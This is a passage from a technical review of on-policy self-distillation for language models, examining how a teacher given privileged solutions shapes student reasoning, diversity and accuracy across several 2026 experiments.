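| Student before training | 15.4% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| SFT | – | 32.1% | 25.4% | 5.0% |
| Token-level distillation | 47.7% | 65.7% | 60.5% | 10.7% |
| Step-level distillation | 57.7% | 84.3% | 82.1% | 10.7% |

Better corrections alone can't easily explain why the maths student beat its teacher by almost 12 points. In training, the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while in the tests all the models sampled at random from their full distributions. The student may therefore have learned to pick likely tokens more often than its teacher did in the tests, which would raise its score without improving its reasoning. Token-level distillation didn't have this advantage because it used the teacher's ordinary probabilities. The household comparison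 is less exact because its results for SFT and token-level distillation come from another team's experiments.

### How much comes from suppressing unlikely tokens?

Ding and Zhang argue that the teacher's judgement may hardly matter. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student reached about the same accuracy on AIME 2024 whether they trained it only on rollouts where the teacher's signal on the final answer had the wrong sign or only on the others. Training on just the 20% of sampled tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability worked as well as training on every token.

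A final experiment removed the teacher and gave each of those unlikely tokens a fixed advantage of −0.5, and the student improved about as much as with distillation. A fixed advantage of +0.2 instead made the student produce garbled text. A version that penalised tokens more heavily where the student was more uncertain reached 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for distillation.

The method works by concentrating the student's probability on tokens that were already likely. When the student samples an unlikely token and the update lowers its logit, the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely tokens gain the most. If the student gives 42 a probability of 0.9 and 48 a probability of 0.1, penalising 48 whenever it appears makes the arithmetic more reliable without any outside knowledge.

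These gains may also be unusually easy to get, because training may mostly have brought back long reasoning that the model had already learned. The student's thinking mode was off, and its responses grew to about 12,000 tokens during training. Zhao and colleagues' model of the same size already scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 before training, with thinking mode on. In Yang, Tang and colleagues' experiments, the same student gained over 13 points from one teacher and about 1 from another, so a teacher's signal does more than penalise unlikely tokens indiscriminately.

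Suppressing unlikely tokens also fails when the student is confident in a wrong answer. If the student gives 48 a probability of 0.9 when the correct answer is 42, then 42 is the unlikely token, and penalising it makes the error more common. Correcting the error requires information from outside the student, such as from a teacher that can multiply or a solution that contains 42.

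## What happens when the targets rest on information the model will not have?

A model that trains on its own rollouts practises in the kind of states it will meet in use. But if a teacher that has read the solution supplies the targets, they rest on information the model will not have in use. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in simulated agents whose teachers could see more than the agents could. The paper uses the term *imitation gap* for the difference between the teacher's behaviour and what the agent learns from it.

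### The student learns an average

Under forward KL, OPSD's best student predicts the average of the teacher's distributions across the possible solutions. The same holds for any information that the teacher has and the student lacks. Call this information $c$, and let $q_c$ be the teacher's next-token probabilities in a given state. Let $\bar q$ be their average over all the values that $c$ could have in that state, weighted by how likely each one is. For any student probabilities $\pi$,

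$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_c\,\|\,\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_c\,\|\,\bar q)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi)$$

This follows from writing $\ln(q_c/\pi)$ as $\ln(q_c/\bar q)+\ln(\bar q/\pi)$ and averaging each part. The average of the second part depends on $c$ only through the weights $q_c$, which average to $\bar q$.

The first term on the right is the mutual information, which remains however long training lasts. The second is zero only if $\pi=\bar q$, so the student learns the average of the targets over the values of $c$ it cannot tell apart. If the state determines $c$, there is only one target, and the student can match it exactly.

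Weihs and colleagues proved this result for cross-entropy. *One Teacher, Many Views* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) gives the proof above for a teacher that sees random parts of a solution.

### A prize behind one of two doors

Averaging good actions can produce a bad one. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The student can open a door immediately, or look first for a penalty of 0.1 and then open the right one. The teacher is given the prize's location, so it opens that door without looking first.

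In the opening state, the target is the left door half the time and the right door the other half. The student learns to open each door with probability 0.5, which earns 0.5 on average, while looking first would earn 0.9.

Training on the student's own rollouts does not fix this. If the student happens to look, the teacher's next target is the correct door, and the student can learn to open it. But the target in the initial state still gives looking a probability of zero, so the loss there is higher for a student that usually looks than for one that guesses, even though looking is the better policy. For a student that looks with probability 0.98 and opens each door with probability 0.01, the forward KL in that state is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. For a student that guesses, opening each door with probability 0.5, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

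The same conclusion holds under reverse KL, where the best student matches the geometric mean of the targets, rescaled to sum to 1, instead of the arithmetic mean. If the teacher assigns probability 0.98 to the right door and 0.01 to each of the other two actions, the student looks 1% of the time under forward KL and about 5% under reverse KL.

Learning from the reward can find the better policy, because looking first earns more than guessing. But the student has to look often enough to discover this, and earlier imitation may have taught it not to. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a task called Poisoned Doors. The first door opens with a long code that never changes, and opening it earns 1. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2 and the rest give a penalty of 2, but only the teacher knows which door has the reward. With four doors, a student that imitates the teacher picks among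 the last three at random and loses 0.67 on average. To do better, it has to unlearn this habit and then find the whole code by chance.

In the experiments, pure imitation earned a reward of −0.59. Pure reinforcement learning earned 0, which is what an agent gets if it avoids the poisoned doors but never finds the code. The usual combinations of the two earned at most −0.17. Only a method that switches between imitating the teacher and learning from the reward, depending on the state, earned the full 1.

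### Information that appears along the way

Sometimes the student comes across the missing information by chance, and imitation trains it to use that information but not to look for it. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student can see only nearby cells, so the averaged target is to step left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. With ten cells on each side and a view of one cell, this random walk takes an average of 91 steps to reach the goal, compared with 19 for walking straight to one end and turning back if the goal is not there.

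Weihs and colleagues trained student agents on a two-dimensional version. The students did nearly as well as possible when their teacher could see only as far as they could, but much worse when it could see even slightly farther.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, show that the source of the states matters a great deal in such tasks. In their simplest example, the same one of five levers is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which lever it is and nearly always pulls it. The student doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a usually accurate signal of whether that lever was correct.

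Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and the signal is accurate 70% of the time. The student pulls its first lever at random and gets a negative signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this lever is correct falls from 20% to about 10%. A student trained only on the expert's episodes puts it at about 89%, because the levers pulled in those episodes are almost always correct and it treats its own random pull as equally strong evidence. It then pulls the same lever again and takes the repeated pull as further evidence. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. A student trained on its own episodes learns that its early pulls are guesses.

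The same thing could happen to a language model after SFT. In the solutions it trained on, the number after "7 × 6 =" is almost always correct, so if the model writes 48 by mistake, it could then treat 48 as correct.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a student trained on its own rollouts can eventually match the expert's average reward if the history reveals the hidden information in the long run and the student can recover from early mistakes. Training on the expert's rollouts gives no such guarantee. The result doesn't help with the two doors, where the student gets information only by choosing to look, whereas every pull in the lever task provides some.

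### Facts and calculations

The student cannot work out where the prize is from the opening state, however much computation it uses. The answer to a mathematical problem, by contrast, follows from the problem itself, so a student with unlimited computation could always reconstruct it.

A real model does only a limited amount of computation before each token, so even an answer that follows from the problem can be as uncertain to it as the location of the prize. Writing out intermediate steps, trying a method and checking the result are its equivalent of looking, and the penalty is extra tokens instead of 0.1. A teacher that has read the answer has little need for these steps.

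A worked solution contains intermediate steps, so the teacher's targets can teach the student to write them. But the solution usually leaves out its author's checking and failed attempts.

Some of a solution's content, such as the choice of method, the order of the steps and the wording, doesn't follow from the problem. Saadi and Wang tested how much these affect the targets, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 500 maths problems with two valid solutions each. They kept the student's rollout the same and changed only the solution in the teacher's prompt. In one state they show, the teacher's five most likely tokens under each solution had only one token in common. Both solutions were correct, so this part of the target reflects the choices of whoever wrote the reference.

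### Fewer expressions of doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how giving a model a solution changes its reasoning. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model different amounts of help on 100 maths problems that it solved only some of the time, and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

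| Added to the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The number of these words fell by 95%, mostly because the responses were much shorter. Their frequency fell from about 14 to about 5 per 1,000 tokens.

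Kim and colleagues then trained the model with SDPO, giving the teacher full solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solutions reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

To test whether the loss of doubt was responsible, they ran GRPO with a penalty each time the model wrote one of the ten words, even in a correct rollout. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt can do harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm comes from losing the words themselves or the reasoning they introduce, since a model that rarely writes "wait" also has fewer occasions to recheck its work.

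In a related experiment, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned models on correct solutions they had written under an instruction not to express doubt. Scores on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. The test has 30 problems, so these are drops of two and four problems.

The harm also depends on how varied the training problems are. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on between 1 and 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. SDPO also lowered the model's score on AIME 2024, whose problems were not in the training data, and the drop was largest when the model had trained on the fewest problems.

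The averaging result helps explain this pattern. A student that repeatedly sees the same few problems can memorise their solutions, and it then has the information the teacher was given. Memorisation does not help with new problems, where the student has learned to write as if it knew the answer. Kim and colleagues point out that SDPO had done well on narrow tasks. The chemistry questions came from six types, and the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems were used for training and evaluation, with some of the tests held back.

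### Losses in thinking models

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied OPSD to models that already reason at length. They trained the models on their own reasoning, cut off at 4,096 tokens, and put full solutions in the teacher's prompt. The table shows average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 16 attempts at each problem.

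| Model | Before training | After OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 Thinking 2507, 4 billion | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo Think, 7 billion | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The smallest model lost 17% of its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had found that OPSD improved the same model, but they trained it on direct answers, with thinking mode off. When Kaur and colleagues also turned thinking off during training, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy (59.0%). OPSD may therefore do less harm when the rollouts contain little deliberation to suppress.

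Training on short rollouts could itself have damaged long reasoning, so Kaur and colleagues also trained the smallest model with a separate 8-billion-parameter teacher and the same length limit. The student's accuracy rose to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt left out the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the prompt included it. Since the length limit was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the solution in the teacher's prompt.

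The trained models performed worse than the originals mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, they did as well as the originals or better. With 32,000 or more, they stopped much earlier and at best matched the originals. OPSD had made their reasoning more compact, which helps when tokens are limited, but had removed much of the benefit of a higher limit.

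Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause in positions where the reasoning could branch. They count a position as a *fork* if the teacher gives every token a probability below 25%. Showing the solution to a 4-billion-parameter teacher in thinking mode reduced forks from about 8.3% to 3.5% of the positions in a typical rollout. It made almost no difference in a model without a thinking mode. The teacher also gave some useful changes of direction a lower probability than the student did. In one rollout that went on to reach the right answer, the log-ratio for the word "but" was −12.7, which means the teacher's probability for it was about 300,000 times lower than the student's.

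After training, the five models wrote somewhat fewer such words. Verification words fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and backtracking words fell from 6.45 to 6.29. A 2% decline in backtracking words is too small to explain much of the lost accuracy by itself. Kaur and colleagues say they have not established the cause. The shorter responses could contribute, as could the loss of branching at positions not marked by such words.

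### Fewer different solutions

A model can also become more accurate on average while solving fewer problems in total. SDPO's teacher often sees another attempt by the student that turned out to be correct. The hidden information is then which of the correct attempts the training program happened to pick. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the best policy for this set-up under reverse KL:

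$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,y')}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial model, $y$ is a rollout, $y'$ is the correct attempt shown to the teacher, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. A rollout becomes more likely if it resembles the attempts the teacher usually sees. In the corresponding formula for reinforcement learning, the exponent contains only the reward, so two correct rollouts keep the relative probabilities they had under $\pi_0$.

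Suppose a model starts 17 × 6 with "10" in 80% of its correct attempts and with "7" in the other 20%. A teacher shown an attempt that starts with "10" gives "10" a probability of 0.95, and a teacher shown one that starts with "7" gives "10" a probability of 0.2. With $\beta=0$, reverse KL raises the share of "10" to about 89%. If the next round of demonstrations comes from the new model, the share rises again. Forward KL would leave it at 80%, because the average of the teacher's predictions is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The narrowing in this example therefore comes from combining hidden information with reverse KL.

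Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the effect on a puzzle in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model must find a path through a graph. Several paths are valid, and some are longer and harder to find. With self-distillation, the model did well on a single attempt at ordinary graphs, but further attempts added little because they mostly repeated the same kind of path. In one set of test graphs, they had broken some paths, so a model needed to know alternatives. The self-distilled model solved none of these graphs.

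Robert and Qader cite a result from the same work for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Neither the average score nor the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities would have shown this decline. The entropy was higher than in a model trained with GRPO that found more varied solutions.

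### Changing what the teacher sees

The most direct remedy is to show the teacher less of the solution. Saadi and Wang make four copies of the solution, each with a random 30% or 40% of its tokens hidden, and average the teacher's predictions across them. On 80% of the problems with two valid solutions, the targets depended less on which solution the teacher had. For four models, average accuracy on competition maths was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points higher than with OPSD. Each gain is small enough to be chance, but all four models improved.

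The paper's proof shows that the best possible student is the same whether training uses one randomly masked view of the solution at a time or averages four. One model scored 40.3% when trained with one masked view, 41.2% with four, and 40.1% with the full solution. If the advantage of four views is real, it must come from steadier updates.

Robert and Qader describe AR-OPD, which combines two teachers. One receives only the first half of the reference reasoning, and the other receives all of it. The target moves 60% of the way from the first teacher's prediction to the second's. If the first gives "wait" a probability of 0.30 and the second gives it 0.02, the target is 0.13. AR-OPD reduced cases in which the student took shortcuts by more than 20%. ATESD instead adjusts how much of the solution the teacher receives according to how fast the student is learning, and it gained 0.95 to 2.33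 points.

Another approach is to give the teacher a plan or hints instead of the solution. In a comparison that Robert and Qader cite, a stronger model taught a weaker one with five kinds of information. The student scored 63.0 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, when the teacher saw nothing extra. It scored 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer and 71.3 when the teacher saw hints for each step but not the working. For 17 × 6, such a hint might be "split 17 into 10 and 7". The teacher still has to multiply, so its predictions remain closer to those of someone working the problem out. Because the teacher was a stronger model, the ranking may not hold for self-distillation.

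The largest reported gain comes from a critique that follows the student's attempt. Kara and Ersoy, also cited by Robert and Qader, use a critic model that copies the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones, in the student's style. For the rollout with 7 × 6 = 48, the teacher would see the student's "10 × 6 = 60" followed by a corrected second line. This critique changes the teacher's predictions mainly where the student went wrong, while a reference solution changes them throughout. Accuracy was 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. The critic also adds a capable model to training, so part of the gain may come from its judgement rather than the form of the critique.

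The choice of teacher prompt seems to matter less when a reward also guides training. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a reward to the teacher's signal and compares three teacher prompts for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The trained model scored 77.3% on AIME 2024 when the teacher's prompt contained the full reasoning and answer, 76.8% when it contained only the answer, and 76.9% when it contained noisy reasoning from another model. Differences on two other competitions were just as small.

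### Following the teacher less where it disagrees

Other remedies keep the teacher's prompt unchanged and reduce the teacher's influence in some states. DemoPSD, as Robert and Qader describe it, uses the teacher's predictions where they are close to the student's and discards them where they are very different, on the assumption that a large difference reflects the hidden information. It outperformed GRPO and SDPO while preserving diversity.

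That assumption can fail. If the student assigns almost all its probability to 48 as the answer to 7 × 6, and the teacher assigns almost all of its to 42, their predictions differ almost as much as they can, and this is where the student most needs correcting.

Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, distinguishes the two cases by training an auxiliary student that only imitates. The main student imitates the teacher where the auxiliary student has learned to predict the teacher's action, and learns from the reward where it hasn't. The weight on imitation is $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the KL divergence between the teacher and the auxiliary student and $\alpha$ is a constant.

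In the opening state of the two-door example, the auxiliary student gives each door a probability of 0.5, so $d$ is ln 2. With $\alpha=4$, imitation gets a weight of 1/16 and the reward gets the rest, which allows the student to learn to look. Once the student has looked, the auxiliary student can predict the teacher perfectly, so the weight on imitation is 1. In the multiplication example, $d$ would start high and then fall, since a student can learn that 7 × 6 is 42.

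In a simulated navigation task where an agent has to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. In another, where the agent has to find a given kind of object, ADVISOR learned faster than reinforcement learning but ended slightly behind, at 29.9% against 31.6%. Applying ADVISOR to a language model would bring back the drawbacks of learning from rewards that self-distillation is meant to avoid.

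### Is information safe if the student can reconstruct it?

Robert and Qader propose a general rule, based mainly on results from robotics, that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives in use, and harmful if it must presuppose or memorise the information. In one of their examples, a driving program with only a camera successfully imitates one that is given the exact position of every car, because those positions are visible in the camera image.

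The averaging result supports the first half of the rule only if the student can reconstruct the information in the state where the target applies. The student facing two doors can find out where the prize is by taking a penalty of 0.1, but imitation fails because the teacher acts on that knowledge before the student has it. A solvable maths problem is similar, since the student could derive the answer by the end of a long rollout but not at the start.

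The second half is too strict. A reference solution to 17 × 6 may begin with "10" or "7", and hiding that choice from the student does no harm, because both openings work and the one the student writes is in its context when it generates the next step. Hidden information is harmful when it lets the teacher skip something the student needs to do.

Memorising can also be the purpose of training. *EDGE-OPD* (2026) gives the teacher background information, such as the name of a persona that the model should adopt. The student can't infer the name from a user's question, but the name is the same for every question, so the average target is the right name. The student never produced the name by itself, so the method worked only with guidance that made the name appear in some rollouts. When the teacher saw worked maths answers instead, the method risked teaching the student to commit to an answer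 too early.

The rule also doesn't predict which kind of information does the most damage. Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to show the teacher, because the student cannot reconstruct it and it leaves the teacher nothing to deliberate about. But in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the final answer did less harm than the full solution, and gave smaller gains when responses had to be short. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* likewise found that a model learned less from a teacher with only the final answer than from one with a full reference response. The final answer alone changes the teacher's predictions very little, which limits both its benefits and its harms.

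Qiu and Agarwal tested more directly whether the teacher prefers steps that the student can build on without the solution. They cut off about 150 rollouts just before an error, and the student generated four continuations of 128 tokens from each. They then picked the continuation that the student itself preferred and the one whose likelihood under the teacher increased most when the teacher was given the solution. The student finished the problem from each of the two without seeing the solution.

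| Qwen3 model | Student's choice | Teacher's choice | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 57.4% | 63.1% | +5.7 (+1.5 to +10.1) |
| 4 billion | 73.7% | 74.3% | +0.7 (−1.7 to +3.0) |
| 8 billion | 80.5% | 79.3% | −1.2 (−3.7 to +1.2) |

Only the smallest model clearly benefited from the teacher's choice. The larger models could finish their own choice of continuation about as often as the teacher's, so the teacher's knowledge of the solution helped them little. At every size, the two choices led to the same number of successes in most cases.

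## Do the gains come from the known solution?

A student can improve under OPSD without learning anything from the solution, because the teacher often has other advantages over the student that can also produce gains. To isolate the solution's contribution, researchers have to train a second student the same way but with a teacher that never sees the solution. Several teams ran this control in 2026, and much of the gain usually remained.

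### The teacher's thinking mode

Zhao and colleagues turn thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student, which gives the teacher a large advantage even without a solution. Qiu and Agarwal tested the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five sets of competition problems, and it scored 16.1% with thinking off and 60.4% with thinking on. Because the teacher has both the solution and thinking mode, comparing OPSD with the untrained model, SFT or GRPO can't separate the effects of the two.

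Qiu and Agarwal separated them by training three sizes of Qwen3 model, with three random seeds for each condition. The teachers always used thinking mode, and the students wrote their rollouts with thinking off. Half of the teachers received the problem and its solution, and the rest received only the problem. The table shows the average accuracy over the five competitions after 100 updates.

| Model and test mode | Before training | Teacher with solution | Teacher without solution |
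|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, thinking off | 8.7% | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| 4 billion, thinking off | 16.1% | 28.7% | 43.9% |
| 8 billion, thinking off | 18.4% | 36.1% | 44.7% |
| 1.7 billion, thinking on | 36.3% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| 4 billion, thinking on | 60.4% | 60.3% | 61.0% |
| 8 billion, thinking on | 62.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% |

With thinking off, students whose teacher lacked the solution scored 15.21 points higher at 4 billion parameters and 8.60 higher at 8 billion. The size of the lead is uncertain, with intervals across seeds of 11 to 23 points at 4 billion and 1 to 13 at 8 billion. Qiu and Agarwal call the effect "reasoning arbitrage", because the student learns to do without thinking some of what the model could already do with it. Even the better 4-billion-parameter student, at 43.9%, was well below the untrained model's 60.4% in thinking mode.

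The solution may have held these students back by making the teacher deliberate less and so pass on less of the thinking mode's advantage. The effect took time to appear, and after 20 updates the students whose teacher had the solution were still one to two points ahead at every model size. But all the students then scored below the untrained model, so the solution had only reduced an early drop in scores.

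The wrong combination of student and teacher modes can greatly reduce accuracy even when the teacher has the solution. In another set of runs, the students wrote in thinking mode and the teachers had thinking off. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in thinking mode fell from 36.3% to 1.3%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 60.4% to 27.6%.

When student and teacher run in the same mode, the student learns nothing from a teacher without the solution. Both start with the same weights and prompt, so $q_t(v)=\pi_t(v)$ for every token, and the derivative of the loss, $\pi_t(v)-q_t(v)$, is zero. The student doesn't change, so every later update is zero too. Any learning must therefore come from what is added to the teacher's prompt. With both in thinking mode, adding the solution raised accuracy on the training problems by 2.8 to 7.4 points after 16 passes through them. In the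 ordinary 100-update runs, however, students trained with the solution scored 2.4 to 3.3 points below the untrained models on the competitions.

### What the teacher can do with a solution

The teacher can use the solution. Qiu and Agarwal tested the teacher on problems that the same model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. They also cut 50 rollouts just after an error and had the teacher finish each one four times. In a third test, they took 200 pairs of partial rollouts, one ending before the student's error and one after it, and had the teacher classify the reasoning so far as correct or incorrect.

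| Test | In the teacher's prompt | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving hard problems | problem only | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| | another problem's solution | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| | correct solution | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Recovering from an error | problem only | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| | another problem's solution | 41.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| | correct solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
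| Flagging an error | problem only | 23.0% | 14.5% | 18.5% |
| | correct solution | 25.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Some of the success on hard problems came from copying the known solution. Among the responses that a judge confirmed had gone from wrong to right because of the solution, a third closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half were self-contained derivations. On the easier training problems, only 10% were close reproductions and 87.5% were self-contained.

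The solution helped the teacher recover from errors but not recognise them. This is possible because a teacher with the solution can rework the problem without finding the student's mistake. When asked whether there was an error, it usually answered no. Its accuracy with the solution, counting both halves of each pair, was 45% to 53%, about what it would have scored by always answering no.

However, OPSD uses the teacher's next-token probabilities rather than its verdicts, and these probabilities could reflect an error that the teacher fails to report. Qiu and Agarwal therefore compared the average forward KL on correct and incorrect rollouts for the same problems. If the teacher disagreed more with incorrect work, the incorrect rollout would usually have the larger KL. In most settings this happened only about half the time, whether or not the teacher saw the solution. This doesn't rule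 out useful signals at particular tokens, because an average over 512 tokens could easily hide one sharp correction.

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* (2026) looks at individual tokens in programs written by a model trained with self-distillation. In 45% to 71% of cases, the token where teacher and student disagreed most belonged to a comment, a docstring (text that documents a function) or another part unrelated to the code's logic. That token was the main cause of the program's failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

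Changing that token could still help even if it is not the error, because a word in a comment can affect the code that follows it. When the teacher took over from that position and wrote the rest, 13.3% of the programs were correct. When the researchers inserted only the teacher's preferred token and let the student continue, 9.9% were correct. Measuring the benefit would also require knowing how often the student succeeds when it samples again from the same position.

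### Solutions to other problems

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct solution with the solution to a different problem and told the teacher that the example came from another problem and was not a hint. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 rose at least as much as with the correct solution. If the teacher's corrections depended on the solution, the swap should have removed the gain. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 31.1% with the correct solution and to 41.4% with other problems' solutions.

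They tested further variations on the 4-billion-parameter model, with thinking off for both student and teacher.

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 18.7% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| Final answer | 15.3% |
| Correct solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 26.1% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5% |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
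| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |

Ichihara and colleagues found that a single worked example, even a wrong one, was more useful than the solution to the problem being solved. They conclude that a substantial mathematical example changes how the teacher writes, and that much of the gain comes from this change. They trained only one model per condition, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

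The second row is puzzling. The modes matched and nothing was added, so the student should not have changed, but it almost stopped solving problems.

The cap $\tau$ on the loss may explain this, because tokens whose loss terms exceed it don't contribute to the update. Qiu and Agarwal set $\tau$ to 0.05, but they note that the scripts Zhao and colleagues released for training with thinking off use $10^{-6}$ for the 4-billion-parameter model and $10^{-7}$ for the 8-billion-parameter one. If applied as written, a cap this small excludes nearly every token to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does.

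Suppose after "7 × 6 =" the teacher gives 42 a probability of 0.99, the student gives it 0.95, and both put the rest on 48. A cap of 0.05 leaves the update towards 42 unchanged, but a cap of $10^{-7}$ removes the term for 42, so the update favours 48 instead. A cap this small can also turn rounding errors into sizeable updates when the two sets of predictions are otherwise identical.

Ichihara and colleagues followed Zhao and colleagues' setup. If they also used the released caps, their results with thinking off may be weak evidence about which solution is worth imitating, because the students were not really imitating the teacher. The students could still have made large gains, since Ding and Zhang's student improved with no teacher.

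Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used a cap of $10^{-7}$ with the teacher's thinking off. Their 8-billion-parameter model went from 35.6% to 59.5% on four maths benchmarks when the teacher was given the correct solution, and to 67.6% when it was given another problem's solution. Qiu and Agarwal's 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the same thinking modes but a cap of 0.05, ended 1.1 points below where it started. The two experiments also differ in data, rollout length and number of updates, so the cap is only one possible reason for the gap.

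Shrestha and Tessier's runs with a thinking teacher used a cap of 0.06 and are easier to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter student averaged 59.4% on maths with the solution and 60.3% without it. After training on science problems, it averaged 60.7% with the solution and 60.8% without, up from 52.8%.

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) also used thinking teachers, and varied how much of the solution the teacher saw. Each of 5,319 problems had six versions of its solution, ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens, all ending in the same answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 1.80 points on held-out problems when the teacher saw no solution, 2.38 when it saw the full trace, and 3.10 when it saw a polished solution of about 500 tokens. The polished solution therefore added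 1.30 points, but this difference is doubtful because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for comparing six versions.

Unlike Ichihara and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of solution mattered. Replacing the polished solution with one of the same length from another problem lowered the student's score by about two points, to roughly what it would have been if the teacher had seen no solution.

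Their results also support the idea of reasoning arbitrage. The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four attempts with thinking off but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. When the students instead trained on long rollouts in thinking mode, with the same teachers and solutions, their performance fell.

### Corrections that the student learns but doesn't use

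Qiu and Agarwal ran a small pilot to test whether good corrections change what the student writes on its own. For each of a set of wrong rollouts, GPT-5.6-Sol found an error and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher was given the instruction and the solution, and continued the rollout from the error. The researchers kept only continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the solution. They then trained the student on these with SFT in place of 25%, 50% or all of its OPSD updates.

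The more corrections the student trained on, the better it predicted corrections for problems it hadn't seen. But all three versions did worse than ordinary OPSD when they had to continue from an error by themselves. Training only on corrections also lowered average accuracy on the five competitions, by 7.25 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.42 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

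One possible explanation is that most tokens in a correction come after it has begun. Once the student has written "wait, 7 × 6 is", 42 is easy to predict, and the student can become good at completing corrections without becoming any more likely to write "wait". The pilot could not have shown much improvement in any case, because it had only 20 to 25 held-out problems per model and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them.

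### Evidence that the solution helps

The solution made a clearer difference in some of the smaller models. Among Qiu and Agarwal's 1.7-billion-parameter students, tested in thinking mode, those whose teacher had seen the solution were ahead at all five checkpoints, by 2.6 points at the end. Shrestha and Tessier found that the solution helped on three maths competitions at 4 billion parameters and on two at 1.7 billion, but their smallest student did better on science problems without it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, showing the teacher the full reasoning trace added 2.0 points after 50 updates for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family. By 100 updates, all the SmolLM3 students had fallen below the untrained model, though the one whose teacher saw the trace had fallen least.

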